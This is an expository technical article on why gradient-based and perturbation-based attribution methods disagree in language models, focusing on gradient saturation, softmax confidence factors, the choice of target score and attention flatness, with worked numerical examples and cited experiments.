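# Gradient saturation as a cause of disagreement between gradient and perturbation attribution in language models

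## What gradients, occlusion and integrated gradients measure

Input attribution methods give each part of a model's input a score for its contribution to a prediction. In a language model, the parts are tokens, which are words or word fragments, and a saliency map shows their scores as shading over the text. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), which describes a software library of the same name, includes an example with the open model Qwen3-0.6B. The example text is a sentence about an interpretability library, continued with "but, for HF language models, it is even better". The token "language" gets the highest score for its contribution to the word "models". Developers use scores like these to debug models and to look for bias.

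Gradient methods take the derivative of the model's output with respect to its input, while perturbation methods change the input, run the model again and record the difference in output. The two are related, because a gradient is the limit of the output change per unit of input change as the perturbation shrinks to zero. They can still disagree about a token, and one cause is gradient saturation. The output is flat around the actual input, so the token's gradient is close to zero, even though removing the token would change the answer. Saturation is not the only cause. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, and it traces many such disagreements to the modelling choices built into each method. Distinguishing saturation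 from the other causes requires exact definitions.

### The target score and the baseline

A transformer language model first looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector of numbers from a learned table. Its layers update these vectors, and a final linear map turns the vector at the last position into one logit for every token in the vocabulary. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each step. A logit is an unnormalised score. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities:

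p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

An attribution explains a single number, the target score f, which can be the logit of the predicted token, its probability p, its log-probability, its log-odds log(p/(1 − p)), or the difference between the logits of two competing tokens. The Interpreto library uses logits by default because the softmax couples the classes. The choice of score affects saturation, since the same model's output can be flat on one of these scales and steep on another.

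Attribution also needs a baseline, an input or embedding that stands for the absence of a token. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue that when people blame something on a cause, they compare what happened with a case in which the cause was absent. For text, they suggest the zero vector as the baseline. The embedding of a mask token or a neutral word can also serve. Below, x₁, …, xₙ are the embeddings of the n tokens, x is the whole sequence, and a prime marks the baseline.

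### Three scores for a token

Gradient × input multiplies the gradient at the actual input by the token's displacement from its baseline:

Gᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∇ᵢf(x)

Here ∇ᵢf is the vector of partial derivatives of the target score with respect to the embedding of token i, and the dot product sums over the embedding's dimensions to give one number per token. With a zero baseline, the displacement is the embedding itself, which is where the method gets its name. Scoring every token takes one forward and one backward pass.

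Occlusion, also called leave-one-out, runs the model a second time with the token at its baseline and takes the difference:

Oᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

It needs a further forward pass for each token. Integrated gradients (IG), which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline sequence to the actual one:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢf(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

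Every token has its baseline embedding at α = 0 and its actual embedding at α = 1. Software approximates the integral with a sum, typically over 20 to 300 points, which adds numerical error.

All three formulas contain the displacement xᵢ − x′ᵢ, explicitly or implicitly. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain its purpose with an investment example. A linear model predicts total capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is 1.05 for x₁ and 10 for x₂, so the next dollar earns more in x₂. But if an investor puts $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂, then x₁ accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000 and x₂ for only $10,000, which reverses the ranking. Ancona and colleagues call the gradients local scores and the contributions to the total global scores. In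 a linear model, multiplying the gradient by the displacement gives the global scores exactly, because the gradient is the same everywhere. In a language model the gradient varies from point to point, so a method's result depends on where it takes the gradient.

### The same gradient, averaged over different points

The formula for occlusion contains no gradient, but the fundamental theorem of calculus supplies one. Let h(α) be the target score when token i sits a fraction α of the way from its baseline to its actual embedding and every other token keeps its actual embedding. Then h(1) = f(x), and h(0) is the score with token i occluded. By the chain rule, the derivative of h is the displacement times the gradient at that point. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives

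Oᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢf(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ + α(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)) dα

Ancona and colleagues state this identity for a zero baseline, and the same argument holds for any other baseline. Each of the three scores is therefore the displacement times an average of the same gradient ∇ᵢf. Gradient × input uses the gradient at a single point, the actual input. Occlusion averages it over the path on which only token i changes, and IG averages it over the path on which all tokens change together. A method misses the effect of token i when f is flat in that token's direction at the points the method uses.

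IG can also miss an effect. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Along IG's path, x₁ is always the smaller of the two, so changing x₂ slightly has no effect on the output, and IG gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. Occlusion lowers x₂ from 3 to 0 while x₁ stays at 1. The output falls from 1 to 0 once x₂ drops below 1, so x₂ gets an occlusion score of 1.

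The identity is exact whenever removal means moving an embedding to its baseline, which includes replacing a word with a mask token or another word. Deleting a token instead shortens the sequence by one, shifts later tokens by one position, and spreads attention over one fewer position. A baseline embedding still occupies its position and can still receive attention. No line in embedding space joins a sequence of n tokens to one of n − 1, so averaged gradients describe deletion only approximately. The quality of the approximation depends on how closely the model's response to the baseline embedding matches its response to having no token there.

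IG satisfies completeness, meaning that its attributions sum to the target score at the input minus the target score at the baseline. Along IG's path, the rate of change of f is the sum over tokens of displacement times gradient, so integrating it shows that the IG scores sum to the total change in f. Occlusion scores need not sum to this change, because occlusion measures each token against a context that still contains all the others. Sarpong and Commey's running example is the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1). With a zero baseline, IG gives each factor ½. Occlusion gives each factor 1, for a sum of 2, although the product only rises from 0 to 1. Both results are correct, since removing either factor alone would bring the product to zero, and the two together account for a total change of 1.

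Ancona and colleagues saw this difference in a network with sigmoid activations that recognises handwritten digits. They deleted pixels one at a time, starting with those that a method ranked highest, and measured how far the output fell. It fell faster at first with occlusion's ranking, but IG's ranking overtook it after about 20 pixels. Their explanation is that occlusion captures the effect of each feature in isolation, while IG captures the effect of many together. They also prove that the methods coincide on every subset of features only if the model behaves linearly. A very shallow network for classifying film reviews came close to linear behaviour, and all the methods they tested on it were practically equivalent. Disagreement between the three scores therefore always indicates nonlinearity, but saturation is only one form of nonlinearity.

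### Saturation, size disagreement and order disagreement

A target score is saturated at a point when small changes to the input barely affect it but larger changes would. The second condition distinguishes saturation from the case where the model ignores a token, which also produces a zero gradient. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) describes saturation as "the flattening of the model's output around the input". Sundararajan and colleagues give a simple example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise. As x goes from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2, the function climbs to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. The gradient at x = 2 is zero, and so is gradient × input. The slope is 1 on the first half of the IG path and 0 on the second, so the average gradient is ½. Multiplying this by the displacement of 2 gives an IG attribution of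 1, which equals the full change in the function.

With one input there is no ranking to get wrong. Two inputs show the more serious problem. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = σ(12x₁ − 6) + 0.2x₂

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic sigmoid, each token has shrunk to a single number, the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). At x₁ = 1 the sigmoid has reached 0.9975 and its slope is 12 × 0.9975 × 0.0025, or about 0.030. About nine tenths of its rise happened between x₁ = 0.25 and x₁ = 0.75, where gradient × input never looks.

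| Method | Where it takes the gradient | Token 1 | Token 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | (1, 1) | 0.030 | 0.200 | 0.230 |
| Occlusion | (α, 1) for token 1, (1, α) for token 2 | 0.995 | 0.200 | 1.195 |
| Integrated gradients | (α, α) | 0.995 | 0.200 | 1.195 |

The target score is 1.195 higher at the input than at the baseline. Occlusion and IG agree here because the two tokens contribute separately, so the effect of changing token 1 is the same whether or not token 2 changes too. Both methods attribute five times as much to token 1 as to token 2, whereas gradient × input attributes nearly seven times as much to token 2 as to token 1.

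This is an order disagreement, meaning that the two methods rank the tokens differently. In a size disagreement, they rank the tokens alike but give scores of very different magnitude, as happens when both tokens pass through the same saturated function. For σ(8x₁ + 4x₂ − 6), with the same input and baseline, gradient × input gives 0.020 and 0.010, IG gives 0.66 and 0.33, and occlusion gives 0.88 and 0.12. The flat sigmoid shrinks both gradients by the same factor, so a saliency map that rescales its colours to the largest score would look the same for gradient × input as for IG. In the earlier function, the flatness affects only token 1, so rescaling the scores cannot restore its top rank.

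The gradient of the earlier function is still correct for small changes. If x₁ falls from 1 to 0.99, the target score drops by about 0.0003, while the same change in x₂ lowers it by 0.002. Token 2 therefore matters more at this scale, and it is a good place to start when looking for the smallest change that shifts the output, as in constructing adversarial inputs. The mistake is to read the gradient as the effect of removing a token. This mistake is easy to make with text because a token cannot change by one per cent. A writer can only keep, replace or remove it, and replacing or removing it is a large change.

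Multiplying the gradient by the input does not make it measure the effect of removing the input either. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), a paper on explanation methods for text, classes the bare gradient as a measure of sensitivity, and both gradient × input and IG as measures of saliency. Ancona and colleagues likewise count gradient × input among the global methods. This classification is a fair description of what the score is meant to express, and it is exact in a linear model. Under saturation, it overstates what gradient × input measures, because the score has the units of a contribution but all its information about the model comes from one point.

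### Activation patching and attribution patching

Researchers who study the internal mechanisms of language models put the same pair of questions to components such as attention heads and neurons. Activation patching runs the model on one prompt, replaces a component's activation by its value on a contrasting prompt, and measures the change in the target score. If the activation is a on the original prompt and a + δ on the contrasting one, and M is the target score as a function of that activation, the effect is

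Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

This is occlusion applied inside the model, with the sign reversed and the other prompt supplying the baseline. It takes a lot of compute because every component needs its own forward pass. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations that one could patch in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a 1,024-token prompt.

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced a linear estimate, ∇M(a) · δ, to replace the second run. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every component at once. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) compares this estimate with the exact effect. Let F(t) be the target score when each component i has moved a fraction tᵢ of the way towards its value on the contrasting prompt, and let vᵢ be the point where component i has moved all the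 way and the others have not moved. The exact effect is F(vᵢ) − F(0) and the estimate is ∂ᵢF(0). By the argument given above for occlusion, the exact effect is the average of ∂ᵢF along the path from 0 to vᵢ, whereas attribution patching uses only its value at 0.

Attribution patching has the same blind spot as gradient × input. Kramár and colleagues report that it overlooks important components when the original prompt puts a nonlinear function in a flat region and the contrasting prompt does not. They also describe a separate cause of oversights. When a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a small error in either one outweighs the net effect.

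Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the gap by adding the next term of the Taylor series, ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. Their reliability score is the size of this term divided by the size of the linear estimate, and they treat values near 1 or above as a warning. The saturated sigmoid of the worked example scores about 6, well above the warning level. But adding the second-order term only raises the estimated drop from 0.030 to about 0.21, against a true drop of 0.995, because the sigmoid has little curvature where it is flat. Their multi-step variant splits the patch into K smaller steps and takes fresh derivatives at the start of each, which amounts to sampling the path that occlusion averages over. Its error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/K². *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) likewise reports smaller errors from gradients at the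 midpoint of a patch than from gradients at its start.

Most of the error in a neuron's attribution score arises downstream of the neuron, so checking whether the neuron itself is saturated will not reveal whether its score is wrong. In three model families, Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of a neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the whole network's response to that neuron. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. The errors are also unevenly distributed across components. In an illustration on the small model GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Errors this concentrated can move those components up or down the ranking, whereas shrinking all the scores uniformly would leave the ranking unchanged.

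## Flatness in the output softmax

When a language model is confident in a token, its output softmax is nearly flat, so small changes to the input barely change the token's probability. Removing an important word can still reduce that probability from 0.99 to nearly zero, but gradient × input on the probability gives every token in the prompt a score near zero.

### How confidence enters the gradient

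Let t be the vocabulary token whose prediction needs explaining, let i run over the rest of the vocabulary, and let ∇ stand for the gradient with respect to the embedding of any one input token. Differentiating the softmax gives the effect of each logit on the probability of t:

∂p_t/∂z_t = p_t(1 − p_t), and ∂p_t/∂z_i = −p_t p_i for i ≠ t

The chain rule adds up these effects:

∇p_t = p_t(1 − p_t)∇z_t − p_t Σ_{i≠t} p_i ∇z_i

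The probabilities sum to 1, so 1 − p_t equals Σ_{i≠t} p_i. Substituting this in the first term gives

∇p_t = p_t Σ_{i≠t} p_i(∇z_t − ∇z_i)

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive an equivalent formula for image classifiers. Each term compares the target class's logit with another class's logit, weighted by that other class's probability. As the target's probability p_t approaches 1, the other probabilities all approach zero, and so does the gradient, even if the logits respond steeply to the input.

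Dividing the weights by 1 − p_t makes them sum to 1, which turns the sum into a weighted average:

g = Σ_{i≠t} [p_i/(1 − p_t)] (∇z_t − ∇z_i)

The derivative of log p is 1/p and the derivative of log(p/(1 − p)) is 1/(p(1 − p)). The gradients of the three targets are therefore

∇p_t = p_t(1 − p_t) g
∇log p_t = (1 − p_t) g
∇log(p_t/(1 − p_t)) = g

All three are parallel, and confidence enters only as a factor in front of g.

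| p_t | Factor for probability, p(1 − p) | Factor for log-probability, 1 − p | Factor for log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.9999 | 0.00009999 | 0.0001 | 1 |

Taking the logarithm of the probability p hardly helps when p is close to 1, since it removes only the factor p from the gradient. Log-odds also removes the factor 1 − p, which is close to 0. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, also prove that the log-odds gradient with respect to the logits has a length between 1 and √2 at any level of confidence. If the log-odds gradient is still close to zero at an input token, the cause is how the logits respond to that token. They may be flat, or their responses may cancel.

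### Why confidence alone leaves the ranking unchanged

For a given prediction, the factor is a single number that multiplies the gradient at every input token. Switching between probability, log-probability and log-odds therefore rescales all the gradient × input scores equally, without changing their order.

Switching from probability to log-probability or log-odds also preserves the signed order of the occlusion scores, but for a different reason. Occlusion removes each input token in turn and measures the new probability, and the token whose removal leaves the lowest probability gets the highest score. Log-probability and log-odds both rise whenever the probability rises, so they preserve this order and the sign of each effect.

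If gradient × input and occlusion rank the tokens differently when the target is the probability, they must disagree in the same way when the target is the log-odds. The confidence factor is 1 for the log-odds, so it cannot have caused the difference in ranking. Output saturation of this kind makes the two methods disagree about the size of the attributions, but a disagreement about their order on a single prediction needs another explanation.

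A model with a two-token vocabulary gives a simple numerical example of the effect, because its softmax reduces to a sigmoid of the difference between the two logits. If f = σ(10x₁ + x₂ − 5), the probability at the input (1, 1) is 0.9975. The baseline is (0, 0). Each cell below gives the scores of tokens 1 and 2, in that order.

| Method | Probability | Log-probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
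| Gradient × input | 0.025, 0.0025 | 0.025, 0.0025 | 10, 1 |
| Occlusion | 0.980, 0.004 | 4.02, 0.004 | 10, 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.90, 0.09 | 4.55, 0.45 | 10, 1 |

On the probability scale, occlusion gives token 1 a score about 40 times as large as gradient × input does, though token 1 ranks first in every cell. The log-odds, 10x₁ + x₂ − 5, is linear, so all three methods give identical scores on that scale.

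The choice of scale changes the ratio between occlusion scores. Token 1's score is ten times token 2's on the log-odds scale and about 230 times token 2's on the probability scale. Removing token 2 lowers the log-odds from 6 to 5, where the sigmoid is still flat, whereas removing token 1 lowers it to −4, past the steep part. A saliency map shaded by changes in probability would leave token 2 blank. A reader could conclude that token 2 plays no part, although both scales rank the tokens identically.

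Lerma and Lucas observed the effect of these parallel gradients in Grad-CAM, a method for image classifiers. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each channel of a convolutional layer, weights each channel by its average, and sums the weighted channels into a heat map. In preliminary tests, the heat maps for the probability and the log-probability were barely distinguishable. In an example image, however, they differed for a variant that accumulates gradients along a path from a baseline. Confidence changes along such a path, so the factor between the two gradients varies. The same applies to IG.

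### When the scale does change the ranking

Ranking words by absolute occlusion score can give a different order in probability than in log-odds. Removing a distracting word often raises the probability of the prediction, which gives that word a negative score. Suppose the probability is 0.99, removing word A lowers it to 0.98, and removing word B raises it to 0.999. In probability, A has the larger effect, 0.010 against 0.009. In log-odds, B has the larger effect, 2.31 against 0.70. With signs kept, A ranks above B on both scales, because A's score is positive and B's is negative. Without signs, B ranks above A in log-odds. Gradient scores don't have this problem, because changing the scale multiplies them all by the same positive factor, which preserves the order of their absolute values too. Dropping signs is common practice for gradients and has some support. In tests on image classifiers,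 Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, found that plain gradient methods consistently did better with absolute values.

Rounding can also change the order. Single-precision arithmetic has no number between about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸ and 1, so a probability close enough to 1 rounds to exactly 1. The computed coefficient of the target's logit gradient, p_t(1 − p_t), is then zero, while the coefficients for the other tokens, −p_t p_i, can stay tiny but non-zero. The computed gradient then combines only the other tokens' logit gradients, so it can point in a different direction from g.

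*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) shows an image that the network ResNet-18 classifies as an axolotl with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. Grad-CAM highlights the animal when applied to the logit but not when applied to the probability. Cai attributes the failure to vanishing gradients. In exact arithmetic, though, a factor that shrinks every gradient equally would cancel when the software rescales the heat map by its largest value. The failure more likely comes from rounding or from the small constant that software often adds to the denominator when it rescales. Computing the log-odds directly from the logits, as z_t − log Σ_{i≠t} exp(z_i), avoids the loss of precision.

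Averaging over several predictions is the most important exception for language models. An answer usually has more than one token, so the natural target is the sum or mean of their log-probabilities. Each position s contributes (1 − p_s) g_s to the gradient of the sum. The factor 1 − p_s is 5,000 times smaller at a position with a probability of 0.9999 than at one with a probability of 0.5, so the more confident position contributes almost nothing to the total. Answer tokens that follow a written chain of thought often have probabilities this high.

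With two output positions, softmax saturation can make gradient × input and occlusion rank the same tokens in opposite orders. Suppose the log-odds are 20x₁ − 10 at the first position and 2x₂ − 1 at the second, both inputs are 1, both baselines are 0, and the target is the summed log-probability. Gradient × input gives 0.0009 to token 1 and 0.54 to token 2, while occlusion gives them 10 and 1. If the target is the sum of the two log-odds instead, both methods give 20 and 2. The output softmax makes gradient × input understate the more important token, token 1, because each token affects a different position and only the first position is saturated.

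Yu and colleagues measured the damage from such averages in training-data attribution, which traces a prediction to training documents instead of input tokens. Many attribution methods of this kind compare the gradient of a query's loss with the gradient of each document's average loss, both with respect to the model's weights. The usual loss is −log p, so the gradient from each token in a document has its own factor of 1 − p. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as the constant value returned by a made-up function, so they knew which documents had taught the model each fact.

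One test used 50 facts, 50 documents for each fact, and an equal number of decoy documents that copied the wording of the queries. Ranking documents by the dot product of the two gradients recovered 1% of the right ones. Keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document raised this to 30%. Replacing −log p with the negative log-odds, while still scoring every token, raised it to 35%, and making both changes raised it to 100%. In a second task, about invented rules for sorting objects, the negative log-odds moved one document from rank 1,499 of 1,500 to rank 12. The highest scores in that document shifted from the names of objects to the words that give the rule's outcome.

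In a more direct check on an existing benchmark, Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents from the training data, retrained the model and measured the loss of factual accuracy. For TRAK, an established method, switching to log-odds increased the drop from 8% to 40% when the most documents were removed. Under log-odds, selecting only the top tokens changed the drop by at most six points, so the improvement came mainly from removing the confidence factor. These experiments used gradients with respect to weights, but the factor 1 − p arises at the output, before the chain rule reaches either the weights or the input, so an input gradient averaged over positions gets the same weighting. How often this changes the ranking of input tokens depends on whether they act on different positions, as in the two-position example.

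### The case for and against the raw logit

Developers can also avoid the factor by explaining the logit z_t instead of the softmax probability. The gradient of z_t contains no p, so it does not shrink as confidence rises, which is why the logit succeeds in the axolotl example. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities but accept that methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, may do better on logits. In tests by Yang and colleagues, logits also helped both plain gradient methods and path methods such as IG locate the responsible pixels.

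The objection is that a logit can change without any change in the prediction. Adding any function of the input, c(x), to every logit multiplies the softmax numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(c(x)), which cancels. The probabilities and their gradients therefore stay the same at every input. The gradient of each logit, however, changes by ∇c(x), which can be arbitrarily large. Lerma and Lucas point out that two training runs could therefore produce networks with identical outputs and very different logit saliency maps. The usual training loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities, so it would be the same for both networks.

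A language model's final linear map is z = Wy, where z is the vector of logits, y is the final hidden vector, and W has one row for each vocabulary token. Adding the same vector v to every row of W adds v · y to every logit. Softmax ignores a shift common to all logits, so the altered model assigns the same probability to every continuation as the original, but an explanation of the raw logit now also includes the input's effect on v · y.

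Lerma and Lucas (2023) built an altered network of this kind in a second paper, *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*. In VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, they summed the activations at the top-left position of the last pooling layer over all channels, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. Grad-CAM on the logits then highlighted the top-left corner of the picture, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Grad-CAM on the probabilities gave the same heat maps as before the change. Further training would not remove the added connection, because the derivative of the loss with respect to the shift is zero.

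The demonstration uses a few images and a deliberately altered network. It shows that logit maps can mislead, but not how large the common shift is in unaltered networks. Lerma and Lucas suggest only that training might conceivably produce such a shift unintentionally. Cai gives an example from an unaltered ResNet-18, using a picture of a boxer dog and a tiger cat. Grad-CAM highlights the boxer when the target is the logit for "tiger cat", but not when the target is the probability.

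Cai's explanation is a theorem about Grad-CAM that restates the gradient formula in terms of heat maps. Let E_k be the heat map for the logit of class k, before Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. The heat map for the probability of class c is then

p_c Σ_{k≠c} p_k(E_c − E_k)

If a region raises the logits for both animals, the subtraction removes the part common to both maps. The theorem holds because Grad-CAM's map is a linear function of the gradients, and the same cancellation occurs in gradient × input.

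Adding the same term to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but it can mislead occlusion as well as gradient × input when they are applied to a raw logit. In the two-token model, let the target's logit be 10x₁ + x₂ − 5 and its rival's logit be 0. Adding 20x₂ to both makes the target's logit 10x₁ + 21x₂ − 5. Gradient × input and occlusion then both attribute 10 to token 1 and 21 to token 2, although token 1 still has the larger effect on the probability. Agreement between the two methods on a raw logit is therefore not evidence that either has found what drives the prediction.

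### Logit differences and log-odds

Both remaining targets address the objection without bringing back the confidence factor. In a logit difference, z_t − z_k, the common shift cancels, and neither logit has passed through the softmax. However, someone has to choose the rival token k. The difference explains only why the model favours t over k, so a different rival can give a different explanation.

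Using the target's log-odds removes the need to choose a rival. The log-odds gradient g is a weighted average of the gradients of the logit differences between the target and each rival, where a rival's weight is its share of the total non-target probability. If one rival has nearly all of that probability, g is nearly the same as the gradient of the logit difference with that rival. The common shift cancels in every difference, so the altered VGG19 would have the same log-odds maps as the original.

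Gradients of the log-odds can also miss a token's effect, because they weight each rival by its share of the non-target probability at the actual input. Suppose the target's logit is 10, one rival's logit is 5, and a second rival's logit is 15 − 20x₁. At x₁ = 1 the second rival has a logit of −5 and a share of about 0.00005, so gradient × input on the log-odds gives token 1 a score of only 0.0009. Removing token 1 raises that rival's logit to 15 and lowers the log-odds from 5 to −5, which gives an occlusion score of 10. A language model could behave this way if one word in the prompt rules out an otherwise likely continuation. Switching to log-odds does not remove this flatness, because it comes from the competition among the rivals and does not depend on how close p_t is to 1. The logit difference between the target and the second rival gives token 1 a score of 20 by both methods, but the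 analyst would have to choose a rival that currently has almost no probability. Running the model with token 1 removed would show which rival to choose.

Cai proposes another compromise, the sum of the logit and the log-probability, whose gradient is ∇z_t + (1 − p_t) g. This gradient stays large enough to use on the axolotl image and does not highlight the boxer in the picture with the cat. At high confidence, though, the second term vanishes, leaving only the gradient of the raw logit, which is sensitive to a common shift in the logits. Log-odds avoids both this sensitivity and the factor (1 − p_t) that shrinks the gradient.

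Most evidence on explaining one class in contrast to others comes from images. Yang and colleagues trained classifiers to switch to a chosen class whenever a picture contained a trigger pattern, so they knew which pixels were responsible. They then restored the pixels that each attribution method ranked highest and checked whether the switch disappeared. For IG and its relatives, contrasting the target class with others worked about as well as explaining the best output chosen by hand, but for plain gradient methods it worked less well than that output. The gap between logits and probabilities also narrowed as the number of classes grew. These results don't settle which output to explain when the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, because the competing tokens are more numerous and often near-synonyms.

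### Changing the target in six language models

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients of different targets in language models. It scores each input token by the length of the gradient at its embedding, without a sign or multiplication by the input. The Semantic Scope uses the raw logit of the correct token. The Temperature Scope uses the length of the final hidden vector y. This length scales all the logits and so controls how sharply the predicted distribution peaks. The Fisher Scope uses the direction in the space of y along which the predicted distribution changes fastest.

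The Fisher Scope is closely related to log-odds. When two tokens hold nearly all the probability, its direction is the difference between their rows of W, and it ranks input tokens as the gradient of the two tokens' logit difference would. Adding the same vector to every row of W does not change it. Liu and colleagues arrived at it because the gradient of a more obvious target, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is unusable. This divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, is zero when the input has not changed and positive otherwise. Its minimum is therefore at the actual input, where its gradient is exactly zero for every token, at any level of confidence. They use the second derivatives instead, which they can obtain from the probabilities and a single backward pass.

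Liu and colleagues tested each method on 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, which contains stories whose last word is predictable only from the wider context, and 1,000 from IWSLT2017, which contains German sentences with English translations. They replaced each method's top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and recorded the fall in the log-probability of the correct token. The table gives the fall averaged over the three rates, with a standard error of 0.01 to 0.02. A larger fall means closer agreement with ablation.

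| Model | LAMBADA: Semantic | Temperature | Fisher | IWSLT2017: Semantic | Temperature | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 1.30 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.68 | 1.86 | 1.77 | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.34 | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.01 | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 1.64 | 1.66 | 1.67 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.39 |
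| Gemma-3 4B | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.81 | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.20 |

The Fisher Scope did better than the raw logit in all 12 combinations, by 0.01 to 0.14. The Temperature Scope did better in eight, tied in one and did worse in three. Its largest gain was 0.21, for Qwen2.5 3B on LAMBADA. Neither target takes the correct token as an input, even though the test measures that token's log-probability. Liu and colleagues suggest that the words that move the whole distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on. The common shift is another possible explanation, since part of a raw logit's gradient may have no bearing on the probability. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and it did not include log-odds as a target.

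The choice of target mattered much less than whether a gradient score was used at all. Removing random tokens lowered the log-probability by only 0.18 to 0.42, so even the raw logit achieved most of the available gain. Liu and colleagues also report that their best Scope significantly outperformed the best established gradient method in 10 of the 12 combinations, but those comparisons change both the formula and the target.

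The gains also depend on what replaces a removed token. When Liu and colleagues used a padding token instead of a zero vector, the Temperature Scope's lead over the raw logit on LAMBADA grew to 0.51 for Qwen2.5 3B. For Gemma-3 1B, all three targets were within 0.01 of one another on both datasets.

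## Flatness inside the network: attention, activation functions and normalisation

The confidence factor of the output softmax multiplies every input token's gradient, because every token's influence passes through that softmax. Other nonlinear functions in a transformer lie on the routes of only some tokens. If a flat attention softmax lies between one word and the output, and a second word reaches the output by another route, gradient × input shrinks only the first word's score. This can reverse the ranking of the two words, and switching from probability to log-odds does not restore it.

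### The gradient of an attention score

An attention head moves information between positions in the text. It computes a query, a key and a value vector at each position. To update one position, the head compares that position's query q with the key k_j of each position j it can attend to, which gives the attention scores a_j = q · k_j/√d, where d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights s_j, which sum to 1, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values v_j, Σ_j s_j v_j. A token can therefore affect the head's output by changing a value, or by changing a query or key and so altering the weights.

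Let z be the target score, here a logit, and let g_j = ∂z/∂s_j be the effect of the weight on position j on the output. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, derive how z responds to a score. Raising a_j increases s_j at the rate s_j(1 − s_j) and lowers every other weight s_k at the rate s_j s_k. The chain rule gives

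∂z/∂a_j = g_j s_j(1 − s_j) − Σ_{k≠j} g_k s_j s_k

The weights sum to 1, so the substitution used for the output softmax gives

∂z/∂a_j = s_j Σ_k s_k(g_j − g_k)

The formula has the same form as the gradient of an output probability, but a transformer has a separate attention softmax for every head at every position, so no single factor applies to all tokens.

The softmax is flat when s_j is close to 0 or 1, so the gradient nearly vanishes. When s_j is close to 1, this happens because every other weight s_k is close to 0. The gradient can also be small without any extreme weight, if all the positions that receive attention have nearly the same g. Edin and colleagues call this form of redundancy attention self-repair.

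### A head with two positions

Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions and g = (5, 0), so z = 5s₁. With two positions, the softmax is a sigmoid of the gap between the scores, s₁ = σ(a₁ − a₂). At a gap of 8, s₁ is 0.9997. If replacing a key changes the gap to −2, s₁ falls to 0.119 and z falls from 4.998 to 0.596, a drop of 4.40. At the original gap, the gradient of z with respect to the gap is 5 × 0.9997 × 0.0003, or about 0.0017. Multiplying this by the change of 10 in the gap gives a predicted drop of 0.017, about 260 times too small.

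Three tokens are enough to turn this error into an order disagreement. Let A, B and C each be 1 when a token is present and 0 when it is absent, and let

z = 5A · σ(10B − 2) + C

Token A supplies the value at the first position. Token B directs attention to that position, and removing token B lowers the gap from 8 to −2. Token C bypasses the head.

| Token | Gradient × input | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|
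| A, supplies the value | 4.998 | 4.998 |
| B, steers attention | 0.017 | 4.402 |
| C, acts by another route | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Gradient × input ranks B last, while occlusion ranks it second. The gradient scores sum to 6.015, and z rises by 5.998 when all three tokens are added. The scores therefore nearly satisfy completeness, even though they miss one of the two most important tokens.

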